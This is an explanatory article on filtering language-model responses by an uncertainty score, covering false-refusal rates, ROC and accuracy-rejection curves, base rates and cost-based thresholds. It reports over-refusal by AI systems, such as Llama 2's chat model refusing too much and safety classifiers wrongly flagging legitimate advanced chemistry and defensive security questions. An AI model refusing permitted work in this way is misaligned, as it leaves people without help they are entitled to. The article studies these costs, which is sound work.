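# Refusing Model Outputs by an Uncertainty Threshold: ROC Curves, Accuracy–Rejection Curves and the False-Refusal Rate

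## What it means to refuse by a score

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, will respond to almost anything a user types. Some of its responses are wrong, some are dangerous, and some answer questions that have no answer. One remedy is a filter that gives each response a number, the *score*, before the user sees it, and withholds the response if the score is above a cut-off, the *threshold*. Withholding a response is called *refusal*, though researchers also call it "abstention" or "rejection". *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 proposal that a classifier should decline to classify when it is uncertain.

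Lowering the threshold makes the filter refuse more bad responses, but also more good ones. How many good responses it must refuse to catch a given number of bad ones depends on how well the score separates the two.

### From one response to a table

Suppose a user asks for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib. The right answer is a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this question as an example because a model given identical instructions sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D. Suppose the model answers G12D, with an uncertainty score of 0.70. The filter refuses if the threshold is 0.60, but shows the user the wrong answer if it is 0.80. If a correct response to another question scores 0.75, any threshold low enough to block the wrong answer also blocks that correct one.

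To judge a threshold, someone has to run the filter over many responses and label each one. A *bad output* is a response that the filter should refuse under the label in use, and every other response is good. With invented numbers, 1,000 responses might fall out like this:

| | Shown | Refused | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Bad | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

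The *base rate*, the share of bad outputs before any filtering, is 20%. The same table gives five more rates, each with a different denominator.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal rate | 150 / 200 | 75% | all bad outputs |
| False-refusal rate | 80 / 800 | 10% | all good outputs |
| Rejection rate | 230 / 1,000 | 23% | all outputs |
| Retained accuracy | 720 / 770 | 93.5% | outputs shown |
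| Share of refusals that were right | 150 / 230 | 65% | outputs refused |

The 80 good responses that the filter refuses are 10% of all good responses but 35% of all refusals, so the error percentage depends on the denominator. The threshold's *operating point* is its removal rate and false-refusal rate, here 75% and 10%.

The operating point stays the same when the mix of good and bad responses changes, provided that the filter still refuses the same share of each kind, but the other rates change. If only 20 of the 1,000 responses were bad, the same filter would refuse 15 of them and 98 good ones. Only 13% of its refusals would then be correct. Retained accuracy would be 99.4%, compared with 98% with no filter.

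These rates have several names in published work. The removal rate is also called the true positive rate or recall, the false-refusal rate is the false positive rate, and the share of refusals that were right is precision. But *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) counts answerable questions as the positive class, so a wrongful refusal becomes a false *negative*. "Abstention rate" is more confusing, because it names two different quantities. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses it for refusals as a share of all queries. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for refusals as a share of the queries that call for refusal, which is the removal rate.

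A subtler difference is whether the label applies to the question or to the response. Wen and colleagues label each question by whether the model ought to refuse it. Refusing an answerable question then counts as a false refusal even if the model would have got the answer wrong. If the model answers such a question and gets it wrong, that counts as a missed refusal in their recall formula. In the table above, the label applies to the response, so refusing a wrong answer is correct. Labelling responses is possible because a filter acts on a response that already exists, and someone can later read what it withheld.

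### Three kinds of bad output

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for refusing by their source, which can be the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Tomani and colleagues ran experiments on the corresponding failures, which are answers to unanswerable questions, wrong answers and unsafe responses. A false refusal deprives the user of something different in each case.

A wrong answer is a failure on a question that has a correct answer. If the filter refuses a correct response to such a question, the user has to look for the answer elsewhere. This is a nuisance when the question is trivia, and worse when the user has no other source at hand.

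Some questions have no answer to get right. Tomani and colleagues give the example "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and grouped them into six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
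- the answer depends on personal viewpoint
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intent is unclear

In one example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner gives a prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to administer, but does not give the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight rather than say nothing. They therefore define refusal much more broadly than withholding a response, and count any response that avoids a direct answer, including one that only adds caveats.

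With this kind of label, a user who gets a false refusal may believe that a sound question is defective and drop it. In Wagner's *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model instructed to check the premises of questions wrongly challenged 57% of the sound ones.

An unsafe response can be entirely correct, and it is often dangerous because it is correct. False refusals on safety grounds fall mostly on people whose legitimate work looks like misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that harmful hacking requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending computer systems. The same problem occurs in chemistry, where the safety filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. An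 average over all traffic would hide the high rate on advanced chemistry questions, because few users ask them.

The labels can also disagree about a single response. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are good under a correctness label but bad under a safety label. So a false-refusal rate means little unless we know which label was used to calculate it. For a related reason, Wagner objects to the usual practice of setting one threshold on one confidence score, and instead sets separate limits for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions.

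### How the scores are computed

**Negative log-likelihood.** A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The negative log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the negative logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. For a three-token response with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, using natural logarithms, the score is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.693 = 1.02. The whole response has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and −ln 0.36 gives the same score. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* that the score takes almost no extra computation, since the model already produces the probabilities when it writes the response.

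Its weakness is that it grows with the length of the response. A twenty-token response in which every token had probability 0.9 scores 2.11, twice as high as the short one, though the model was never in much doubt. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, giving 0.105 for the long response and 0.34 for the short one. The exponential of this average is the perplexity, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) treats as the length-normalised form of the same score. Farquhar and colleagues use such averaging but concede that it has little theoretical justification. It in effect assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

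**Predictive entropy** is the average negative log-likelihood of several answers sampled from the model for the same question. The score is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible responses, so it is a property of the question more than of any one response.

Predictive entropy treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy. A smaller language model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and if they do, they go into one cluster. In the paper's example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the answers are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy, −Σ p ln p over the three strings, is 0.94. Merging the two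 Paris answers leaves clusters of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the answers were "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with the same probabilities, none would merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

Farquhar and colleagues added a version that counts samples instead of using token probabilities. If nine of ten answers mean Paris and one means London, the result is again 0.33. For sotorasib, five answers of G12C and five of G12D give 0.69. Ten answers of G12D give zero, the lowest possible score, although all ten are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently.

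Implementations of semantic entropy use different formulas. Kuhn and colleagues, and later Tomani and colleagues, estimate it with a plain average of −ln p over the clusters. For the clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20. Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, which gives 0.33, so a threshold that suits one formula won't work for the other. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaced the implication check with distances between numerical representations of the answers.

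**Hedge-word score.** Tomani and colleagues also counted words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in the response, a score they called In-Dialogue Uncertainty. It can be computed from the text alone. Because the count is a small whole number, many responses tie, and a threshold must accept or refuse all responses with the same count together.

**Stated confidence.** A developer can ask the model how confident it is. Hobelsberger and colleagues describe a prompt that yields a reply such as "Answer: 42. Confidence: 80". To turn this number into an uncertainty score, the developer subtracts it from 100, so 80 becomes 20. Models tend to overstate their confidence. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small Llama model they tested stated an average confidence of 98.8% and got 65.1% right. A developer can adjust the threshold to allow for overstatement, but with an average so close to 100%,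 most responses must have almost the same score, which makes them hard to separate with a threshold. Verbal scales are also coarse. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which allows nine possible thresholds. There is also some doubt about what stated confidence measures, since *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found it more closely tied to whether the model later stood by its answer than to whether the answer was right.

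A **probe** is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes at every token. In the simplest form, described in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the probe multiplies each number in one hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The developer can read the hidden state before the model begins to answer or after it has finished. Kramár and colleagues worked on probes for Gemini, Google's language model, that read the user's request; their linear version averages over all the request's tokens. A probe adds little computation because the model computes the hidden states anyway, but it needs labelled examples to learn from and may do badly on text unlike them.

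**A separate safety classifier.** A second language model can read the conversation and judge it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) trains a model that takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The score is the probability of that first token. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a similar classifier with the labels "Yes" and "No", and adds up the probabilities of each label's spelling variants before comparing the two. The threshold is adjustable because these classifiers use probabilities. Kramár and colleagues also tested general-purpose Gemini models with a detection prompt, but used only the written verdict, so there was no threshold to adjust.

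### Filters and trained refusal

Chat models also refuse without any filter, because their developers trained them on examples of refusal. On a fixed set of questions under fixed instructions, such a model has one removal rate and one false-refusal rate, and so a single operating point. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refusal Tokens* that moving that point normally means changing the proportion of refusals in the training data and training again. They suggest that Llama 2's chat version refused too much most likely because its training data held too many refusals.

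Jain and colleagues' own method turns trained refusal back into a filter. During training, they put one marker in front of every refusal and a different one in front of every ordinary response. After training, the probability that the model gives the refusal marker at the start of a response serves as a score. The developer picks a threshold, and the model writes a refusal only when the score is above it. They tested this on 1,000 queries that a model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Moving the threshold changed both the removal rate and the false-refusal rate without retraining.

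Instructions can also give a model a few operating points instead of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed that tests state a confidence target in the prompt and that a model answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the target. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model along similar lines, rewarding a refusal more than an error and less than a success. They set the reward for a refusal at five levels and tied each level to an instruction, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses, which gave one model five operating points. A threshold on a finely graded score offers many more, and a developer can move it without having planned for each setting during training.

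In practice developers use both refusal training and score-based filtering. Kramár and colleagues turned to probes because training a model to reject harmful requests is not yet robust enough by itself. A filter on responses then scores only what the trained model has not already refused. The base rate of harmful responses therefore depends on the model, and the retained accuracy and the share of the filter's refusals that are correct change with that base rate.

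## How ROC and accuracy–rejection curves are built, and how to convert one into the other

Each threshold gives one operating point, and plotting the points for all thresholds produces a curve. A *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) has the false-refusal rate on the horizontal axis and the removal rate on the vertical axis. An *accuracy–rejection curve*, or ARC, has the rejection rate on the horizontal axis and retained accuracy on the vertical axis.

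Published results mix ROC curves and accuracy–rejection curves (ARCs). In their main figure, Tomani and colleagues drew ARCs for wrong answers and unsafe responses but a ROC curve for unanswerable questions. To compare how well refusal worked across the three, a reader has to convert some of the curves first.

### From ten responses to two curves

Suppose a model has given ten responses, six good and four bad, and each has a score. At first the threshold is above the highest score, so the filter refuses nothing. The researcher then lowers the threshold past one response at a time and calculates the rates after each step.

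| Number refused | Latest response refused | Removal rate | False-refusal rate | Rejection rate | Retained accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6/10 = 60% |
| 1 | bad, score 0.95 | 25% | 0% | 10% | 6/9 = 66.7% |
| 2 | bad, 0.90 | 50% | 0% | 20% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 3 | good, 0.80 | 50% | 16.7% | 30% | 5/7 = 71.4% |
| 4 | bad, 0.70 | 75% | 16.7% | 40% | 5/6 = 83.3% |
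| 5 | good, 0.60 | 75% | 33.3% | 50% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 6 | good, 0.50 | 75% | 50% | 60% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 7 | bad, 0.40 | 100% | 50% | 70% | 3/3 = 100% |
| 8 | good, 0.30 | 100% | 66.7% | 80% | 2/2 = 100% |
| 9 | good, 0.20 | 100% | 83.3% | 90% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 10 | good, 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0/0 |

The ROC curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the filter refuses nothing, and ends in the top right, where it refuses everything. Each of the four bad responses moves the curve up by a quarter, and each of the six good ones moves it right by a sixth. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.83. The bad response has the higher score in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of one bad and one good response. The area equals this fraction because each good response adds a column whose height is the share of bad responses that score above it.

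The ARC starts at 60%, the model's accuracy with no filter. Refusing a bad response raises retained accuracy, and refusing a good one lowers it unless no bad responses are left. The curve dips at the third, fifth and sixth refusals because the filter refuses good responses while bad ones remain. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) describes a steady rise as the sign of an effective score. On a large test set, single refusals have no visible effect, and the curve falls only if a batch of newly refused responses was more accurate than the set of responses retained just before the filter refused that batch.

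Both curves depend only on the order of the scores. If a developer replaces the average negative log-likelihood with its exponential, the perplexity, every score changes and the threshold has to change too, but both curves stay the same.

The two curves have different practical uses. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) uses both to evaluate software that grades short exam answers and refers low-confidence answers to a person. The ROC curve shows how well the software's confidence separates its correct grades from its mistakes. The ARC shows how accurate the automatic grades are at each rejection rate, which here is the share of answers a person has to grade.

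### Random and perfect scores

If the scores are random numbers, a filter that refuses 30% of responses will on average refuse 30% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. The removal rate equals the false-refusal rate at every threshold, so the ROC curve is the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. The proportion of good responses among those that remain stays the same on average, so the ARC is a flat line at 60%. With only ten responses, any single random ordering will deviate from both lines.

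A perfect score ranks all four bad responses above all six good ones. The ROC curve then runs up the left edge and along the top, with an area of 1. The ARC rises through 66.7%, 75% and 85.7% to 100% at a rejection rate of 40%, the base rate of bad responses. No score can reach 100% at a lower rejection rate, because the filter must refuse all four bad responses. Up to that rate, the highest possible retained accuracy is the starting accuracy divided by the share of responses that remain.

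Working out this ceiling first makes an ARC easier to judge. In the table, retained accuracy at a rejection rate of 20% is 75%, which is the highest any score could achieve. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the prediction rejection ratio, which accounts for the ceiling by placing a score on a scale from random refusal to an oracle that refuses every wrong answer first. Averaged over the first ten rows of the table, retained accuracy is 81.1%. It would be 60% for a random score and 88.7% for a perfect one, so this score is 74% of the way from random to perfect.

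### Ties and coarse scores

Now suppose the developer throws away those scores and counts hedge words in the same ten responses.

| Hedge words | Bad responses | Good responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |

Because of the ties, the developer has only four options: refuse nothing, refuse the three responses with two hedge words, refuse the six with at least one, or refuse everything. Only the middle two are useful, with removal rates of 50% and 75% and false-refusal rates of 16.7% and 50%, respectively. A developer willing to accept a false-refusal rate of 10% cannot set a threshold that gives that rate.

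Researchers usually join such points on a ROC curve with straight lines, which is valid because a filter can reach the points in between by refusing tied responses at random. If it refused each response containing two hedge words with 60% probability, its false-refusal rate would average 10% and its removal rate 30%, which is a point on the line. The area under the joined curve is 0.69, which is again the share of pairs in which the bad response scores higher, counting each tied pair as half.

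Plotting software can mishandle ties if it goes through the responses one at a time. If it happens to put the bad responses first in each tied group, it will draw the same ROC curve for the hedge-word count as for the original scores, with an area of 0.83. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) warns against sorting tied items by correctness for this reason, and averages over all possible orders of the tied items. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of image classifiers, does the same, so its results don't depend on the order of the examples in a file.

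Stated confidence produces ties too. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) asked nine language models to make yes-or-no judgements on three sets of questions and state their confidence in each. In the 25 combinations of model and question set that they could analyse, the stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of the judgements had the same stated confidence. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini used only two levels of confidence. A score with six values allows at most six non-trivial operating points, so the curves look like staircases.

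These scores often ranked the judgements well but took too few distinct values. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried, which suggests that the extra digits were noise. Recalibration doesn't help either, because it gives tied responses the same new value. Asking each model ten questions about every item and combining the replies raised the median number of distinct values to 228, at ten times the cost. This gave finer control but often didn't improve the curve. The single stated confidence had the better area under the curve in 12 combinations, and the combined score did in 10.

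*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found a similar gap on mathematics problems. Three training methods that have the model write out its confidence produced between 15 and 22 usable thresholds, whereas a method that reads a finely graded score from the model produced 372. For one of the three, on programming problems, half of all answers shared the highest confidence value, so no threshold could pick out the most confident third.

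On an ARC, unlike a ROC curve, straight lines between points are wrong. With the hedge-word count, retained accuracy is 60% when the filter refuses nothing and 71.4% when it refuses the three responses with two hedge words. A straight line between these points gives 67.6% at a rejection rate of 20%. To reach that rate, the filter would refuse two of the three tied responses at random, leaving eight responses, of which 5⅓ are good on average. Retained accuracy is then 5⅓ / 8, or 66.7%. The true path is below the line because the denominator of retained accuracy also shrinks as the filter refuses more.

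The difference is small here but grows with the gap between points. Hanczar (2019), in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*, showed that the usual straight-line interpolation on a plot of error rate against rejection rate overestimates a classifier's performance, and proposed a correction. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, had pointed out that straight lines are also incorrect on precision–recall curves, where precision is also a fraction with a changing denominator.

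### How to read an accuracy–rejection curve

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed the ARC for medical software that classifies patients by their gene activity. Earlier comparisons had required every classifier to label every sample. In medicine it is often safer to withhold a label when confidence is low, and they suspected that the best classifier without this option might not be the best with it. They defined the ARC as a classifier's accuracy as a function of its rejection rate, and plotted it in steps of 0.2%.

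Two classifiers can start from different accuracies, because each makes its own mistakes. Nadeem and colleagues described three ways in which their curves can relate:

- **Crossing.** One classifier is more accurate at low rejection rates and the other at high ones. In one simulation, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate without rejection and a random forest 85%, but the random forest was ahead when both rejected half the samples.
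- **Diverging.** The curves almost coincide when the classifiers reject little, then separate.
- **Evenly spaced.** The distance between the curves hardly changes, so rejection makes no difference to the choice.

Ninety experiments on simulated data produced 43 cases of crossing curves, 64 of diverging curves and 22 of evenly spaced curves. Each experiment compared five classifiers, which form ten pairs, so we can't tell from these counts how often any given pair crosses. The counts do show that accuracy without rejection is an unreliable guide to accuracy with rejection.

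The same can happen with language models. Suppose one model is 90% accurate but its uncertainty score is random, while another is 80% accurate and its score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The first model's ARC is flat at 90%. The second model's ARC starts at 80% and reaches 90% at a rejection rate of 11%. Below that rate, users see fewer wrong answers from the first model, even though its ROC curve is the diagonal.

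A developer can read an ARC from either axis. If the application requires a certain accuracy, the developer draws a horizontal line at that height and picks the classifier whose curve reaches it at the lowest rejection rate. If the application limits the rejection rate, the developer draws a vertical line at that limit and picks the classifier whose curve is highest there. Because real curves dip, the horizontal line can meet one curve several times. In the ten-response table, retained accuracy reaches 75% at a rejection rate of 20%, drops below it at 30% and recovers at 40%. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) says the developer should choose the threshold with the lowest rejection rate among those that meet the required accuracy, which here means a rejection rate of 20%. That threshold may not give the same accuracy on new responses.

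Nadeem and colleagues ended every ARC at 100% rejection and 100% accuracy. This endpoint is a convention, because retained accuracy is 0/0 when the filter has refused every response. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore defines the error rate only for thresholds that leave at least one response.

An accuracy–rejection curve may be far from 100% just before it ends, because the right-hand end depends on the few responses with the lowest uncertainty scores, and some of those may be wrong. If the model repeats a wrong answer in every sample, such as G12D for sotorasib, a filter based on semantic entropy refuses that answer among the last. If it is the last response retained, accuracy is 0% immediately before the conventional jump to 100%.

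The convention is most misleading for coarse scores. With the hedge-word count, the last real point on the ARC is at a rejection rate of 60% and a retained accuracy of 75%. A straight line from there to the corner passes through 87.5% at a rejection rate of 80%. But the four remaining responses are tied, so if the filter refuses two of them at random, the other two are still 75% accurate on average.

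The choice of endpoint also changes the area under the curve. *CUSP* (2026) ends the curve at the last point where at least one response remains. For the ten original scores, this gives an area of 0.73, compared with 0.83 if the curve continues to the corner. With 1,000 responses the difference would be at most 0.001, so the choice matters only for small test sets.

### Converting between the curves

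Let *b* be the base rate, *T* the removal rate and *F* the false-refusal rate. Bad responses that the filter refuses make up a share *bT* of all responses, and good responses that it refuses make up (1 − *b*)*F*. The rejection rate *r* is their sum:

*r* = *bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*

The good responses that users still see make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) of all responses, and everything users see makes up 1 − *r*. Retained accuracy *a* is the first divided by the second:

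*a* = (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) / (1 − *r*)

At the fourth refusal in the ten-response table, *b* is 0.4, *T* is 0.75 and *F* is 1/6. The formulas then give *r* = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and *a* = 0.5 / 0.6 = 83.3%, which match the table. Medical statistics uses the same relation. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) gives a formula for the false nondiscovery rate, the share of patients with a negative test who have the disease. This corresponds to 1 − *a*, the share of bad responses among those shown.

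To go from an ARC to a ROC curve, let *a*₀ be the accuracy without a filter, which is 1 − *b*. Good responses made up *a*₀ of all responses before filtering, and those still shown make up *a*(1 − *r*). The filter has refused the rest, so

*F* = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) / *a*₀

The same argument for the bad responses gives

*T* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) / (1 − *a*₀)

For the fourth refusal, *F* is 1 − 0.5/0.6 = 16.7% and *T* is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 75%.

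An ARC can be converted to a ROC curve without any other data, because its left end gives the base rate *a*₀. Converting a ROC curve to an ARC requires getting *a*₀ from another source, since the ROC curve does not include it.

Rounding can make the reverse conversion imprecise when bad responses are rare. Suppose 1% of responses are bad, the filter refuses 10.6% of all responses, and a paper reports a retained accuracy of 99.7%. The unrounded accuracy could be anywhere from 99.65% to 99.75%, so the removal rate could be from 69% to 78%.

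The conversion also shows that if two scores rank the same responses, and one score's ROC curve is above the other's along its whole length, its ARC is above the other's too. At a fixed rejection rate, refusing more bad responses means refusing fewer good ones, so retained accuracy is higher. Davis and Goadrich proved a matching result for ROC and precision–recall curves. The rule fails for two models with different accuracies, as in the example of the 90% model with the random score.

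### What the base rate changes

Suppose a filter has a removal rate of 70% and a false-refusal rate of 10%, and a developer runs it on three sets of 1,000 responses.

| | 500 bad | 100 bad | 10 bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad responses refused | 350 | 70 | 7 |
| Good responses refused | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| All responses refused | 400 | 160 | 106 |
| Accuracy without the filter | 50% | 90% | 99% |
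| Retained accuracy | 75% | 96.4% | 99.7% |
| Share of refusals that were right | 87.5% | 44% | 6.6% |

At this threshold and every other, the three columns share one point on the ROC curve but give three different points on the ARC. Changing only the base rate therefore moves the ARC, including its left end, but not the ROC curve. In practice, a change in the base rate often brings different kinds of bad response, such as responses to a new type of attack, and then the ROC curve can move too.

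The share of refusals that are correct is *bT*/*r*, which falls as bad responses become rarer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applied this formula to detectors of AI-generated images, assuming that 1% of images were artificial. Under that assumption, 57% of a single detector's alerts would be correct, but only 13% of the alerts from an ensemble of several detectors, whose false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

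Test sets with equal numbers of good and bad responses hide this problem. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), therefore also reports what share of flags would be correct at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It calculates these shares from the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals for the removal and false-refusal rates. Otherwise, if a filter happened to flag none of the harmless test cases, all its flags would appear correct at any base rate.

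The caution matters even when a filter flags none of 200 harmless texts, because the 95% interval used in the audit still includes false-refusal rates of up to 1.9%. At that upper limit, with a removal rate of 70% and a base rate of 1%, only 27% of the filter's refusals would be right.

A low base rate also flattens the ARC. In the last column of the table, the filter removes 70% of the bad responses, yet accuracy rises by less than one percentage point because it could rise by only one. On a graph from 0% to 100%, this curve is hard to tell from that of a random score. The ROC curve makes the difference clear but does not show that 99 of the 106 refusals were mistakes. For rare failures such as unsafe responses, a ROC curve together with a realistic base rate is more informative than an ARC from a test set with a different mix.

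Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, found a related weakness in the ARC. They used 147 samples from patients with adrenal tumours, about 30% of them malignant. As the threshold became stricter, accuracy on the remaining samples rose while precision and recall fell, so the ARC made the classifier look better than it was on the class of interest. They therefore plotted precision and recall against the share of samples retained. In their data one diagnosis was less common than the other, whereas in the table above the errors are rare. But a language model's retained accuracy also averages over everything users ask, so it can rise while responses to an uncommon and dangerous kind of question get worse.

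### The risk–coverage curve

Many papers plot the same information as a *risk–coverage curve*. Coverage is the share of responses that the filter lets through, 1 − *r*, and risk is the error rate among them, 1 − *a*. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses the term "risk-coverage trade-off" for how a classifier gains accuracy by declining to classify some cases. Rotating the ARC by 180 degrees gives the risk–coverage curve, so the ARC point at 40% rejection and 83.3% accuracy becomes a point at 60% coverage and 16.7% risk. A lower curve is better, and the area under it is 1 minus the area under the ARC if the endpoint is treated the same way in both.

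Risk can also be more general than an error rate. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average loss on the accepted cases, where the loss can be any number that measures how bad an output is. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is the error rate. A developer could instead give a dangerous response a loss of 10 and a slightly inaccurate one a loss of 1. The resulting curve would have no matching ARC, because its height would no longer be a share of responses.

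The choice of loss can also change which score works best. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied software that identifies molecules from mass spectra by predicting a molecule's structural features and then ranking candidates from a database. Uncertainty about the ranking worked best for deciding when to refuse if the loss was failure to find the right molecule, but uncertainty about the features worked better if the loss measured how far the predicted features were from the true ones.

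Zhou and colleagues also showed that the area under the risk–coverage curve is a weighted average of the losses, with more weight on responses the model was more confident in. A bad response with a high uncertainty score is refused early, so it affects the curve only while few responses have been refused. One with a low score stays among the accepted responses at almost every threshold. In the ten-response example, the weights of the four bad responses, from the highest score to the lowest, are 0.10, 0.21, 0.48 and 1.10. Their sum, 1.89, divided by ten gives an area of 0.19. The bad response that scored 0.40 accounts for 58% of that area.

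## How a threshold is chosen and held to a false-refusal rate

A developer has to run the filter at one operating point on its curve. Choosing that point means deciding how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with a missed bad response. The developer then has to make sure the filter keeps to the chosen false-refusal rate on new, unlabelled responses.

### Chow's rule

Chow's 1957 paper on machines that recognise printed characters, and his 1970 paper, compare the cost of an error with the cost of refusing. Suppose a misread character costs $1 to correct, and paying a person to read it costs 10 cents. If the machine has a 4% chance of being wrong, accepting its reading costs 4 cents on average, which is less than paying the person. If the chance is 25%, accepting costs 25 cents on average, and the machine should refuse. The machine should therefore refuse when the probability of error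 exceeds the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error, which is 10% in this example. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, notes that this rule gives the lowest possible error rate for a given rejection rate, provided that the probabilities are exactly right.

Chow's rule charges for every refusal. That makes sense for a character reader, because a person has to read each rejected character. A chatbot that withholds instructions for a nerve agent has cost nobody anything, so it is more natural to charge only for wrongful refusals. Let *c*_f be the cost of refusing a good response, *c*_m the cost of showing a bad one, and *p* the probability that a particular response is bad. Showing the response costs *c*_m*p* on average, and refusing it costs *c*_f(1 − *p*). Refusing is cheaper when

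*p* > *c*_f / (*c*_f + *c*_m)

If missing a bad response is as harmful as refusing a good one, the filter should refuse whenever the response is more likely bad than good. If missing a bad response is nine times as harmful, the filter should refuse whenever the probability that the response is bad exceeds 10%.

### The matching point on the ROC curve

Many scores are not probabilities, so a developer can't compare them with *c*_f / (*c*_f + *c*_m) directly. The ROC curve gives another way to find the cheapest threshold. With the base rate *b*, removal rate *T* and false-refusal rate *F* as before, the average cost per response is

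*c*_m*b*(1 − *T*) + *c*_f(1 − *b*)*F*

Lowering the threshold a little raises both *T* and *F*. It saves *c*_m*b* for each unit of *T* and costs *c*_f(1 − *b*) for each unit of *F*. It therefore pays to keep lowering the threshold as long as the ROC curve is steeper than

*c*_f(1 − *b*) / (*c*_m*b*)

This is the same as the rule for probabilities. The slope of the ROC curve at a given score is the frequency of that score among bad responses divided by its frequency among good ones. Multiplying the slope by *b*/(1 − *b*) gives the odds that a response with that score is bad, and the filter should refuse when those odds exceed *c*_f/*c*_m.

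In the ten-response example, *b* is 0.4. Suppose a missed bad response costs 1.5 times as much as a wrongful refusal. The critical slope is then 0.6 / (1.5 × 0.4) = 1. Going from two refusals to four raises the removal rate by 25 points and the false-refusal rate by 16.7 points. The slope is 1.5, which is above the critical slope, so the extra refusals are worthwhile. Going from four to seven raises the rates by 25 and 33.3 points, and the slope of 0.75 is too low to justify the change. Adding up the costs directly also favors four refusals. In units of one wrongful refusal, the total cost is 3 after two refusals, 2.5 after four and 3 after seven. If a missed bad response cost three times as much as a wrongful refusal, the critical slope would be 0.5, and going on to seven refusals would be worthwhile.

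For any two positive penalties, the threshold with the lowest total penalty in this example gives two, four or seven refusals. The points for these thresholds lie on the convex hull of the ROC curve, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched over the curve from above. Tortorella uses the hull to search for the best thresholds.

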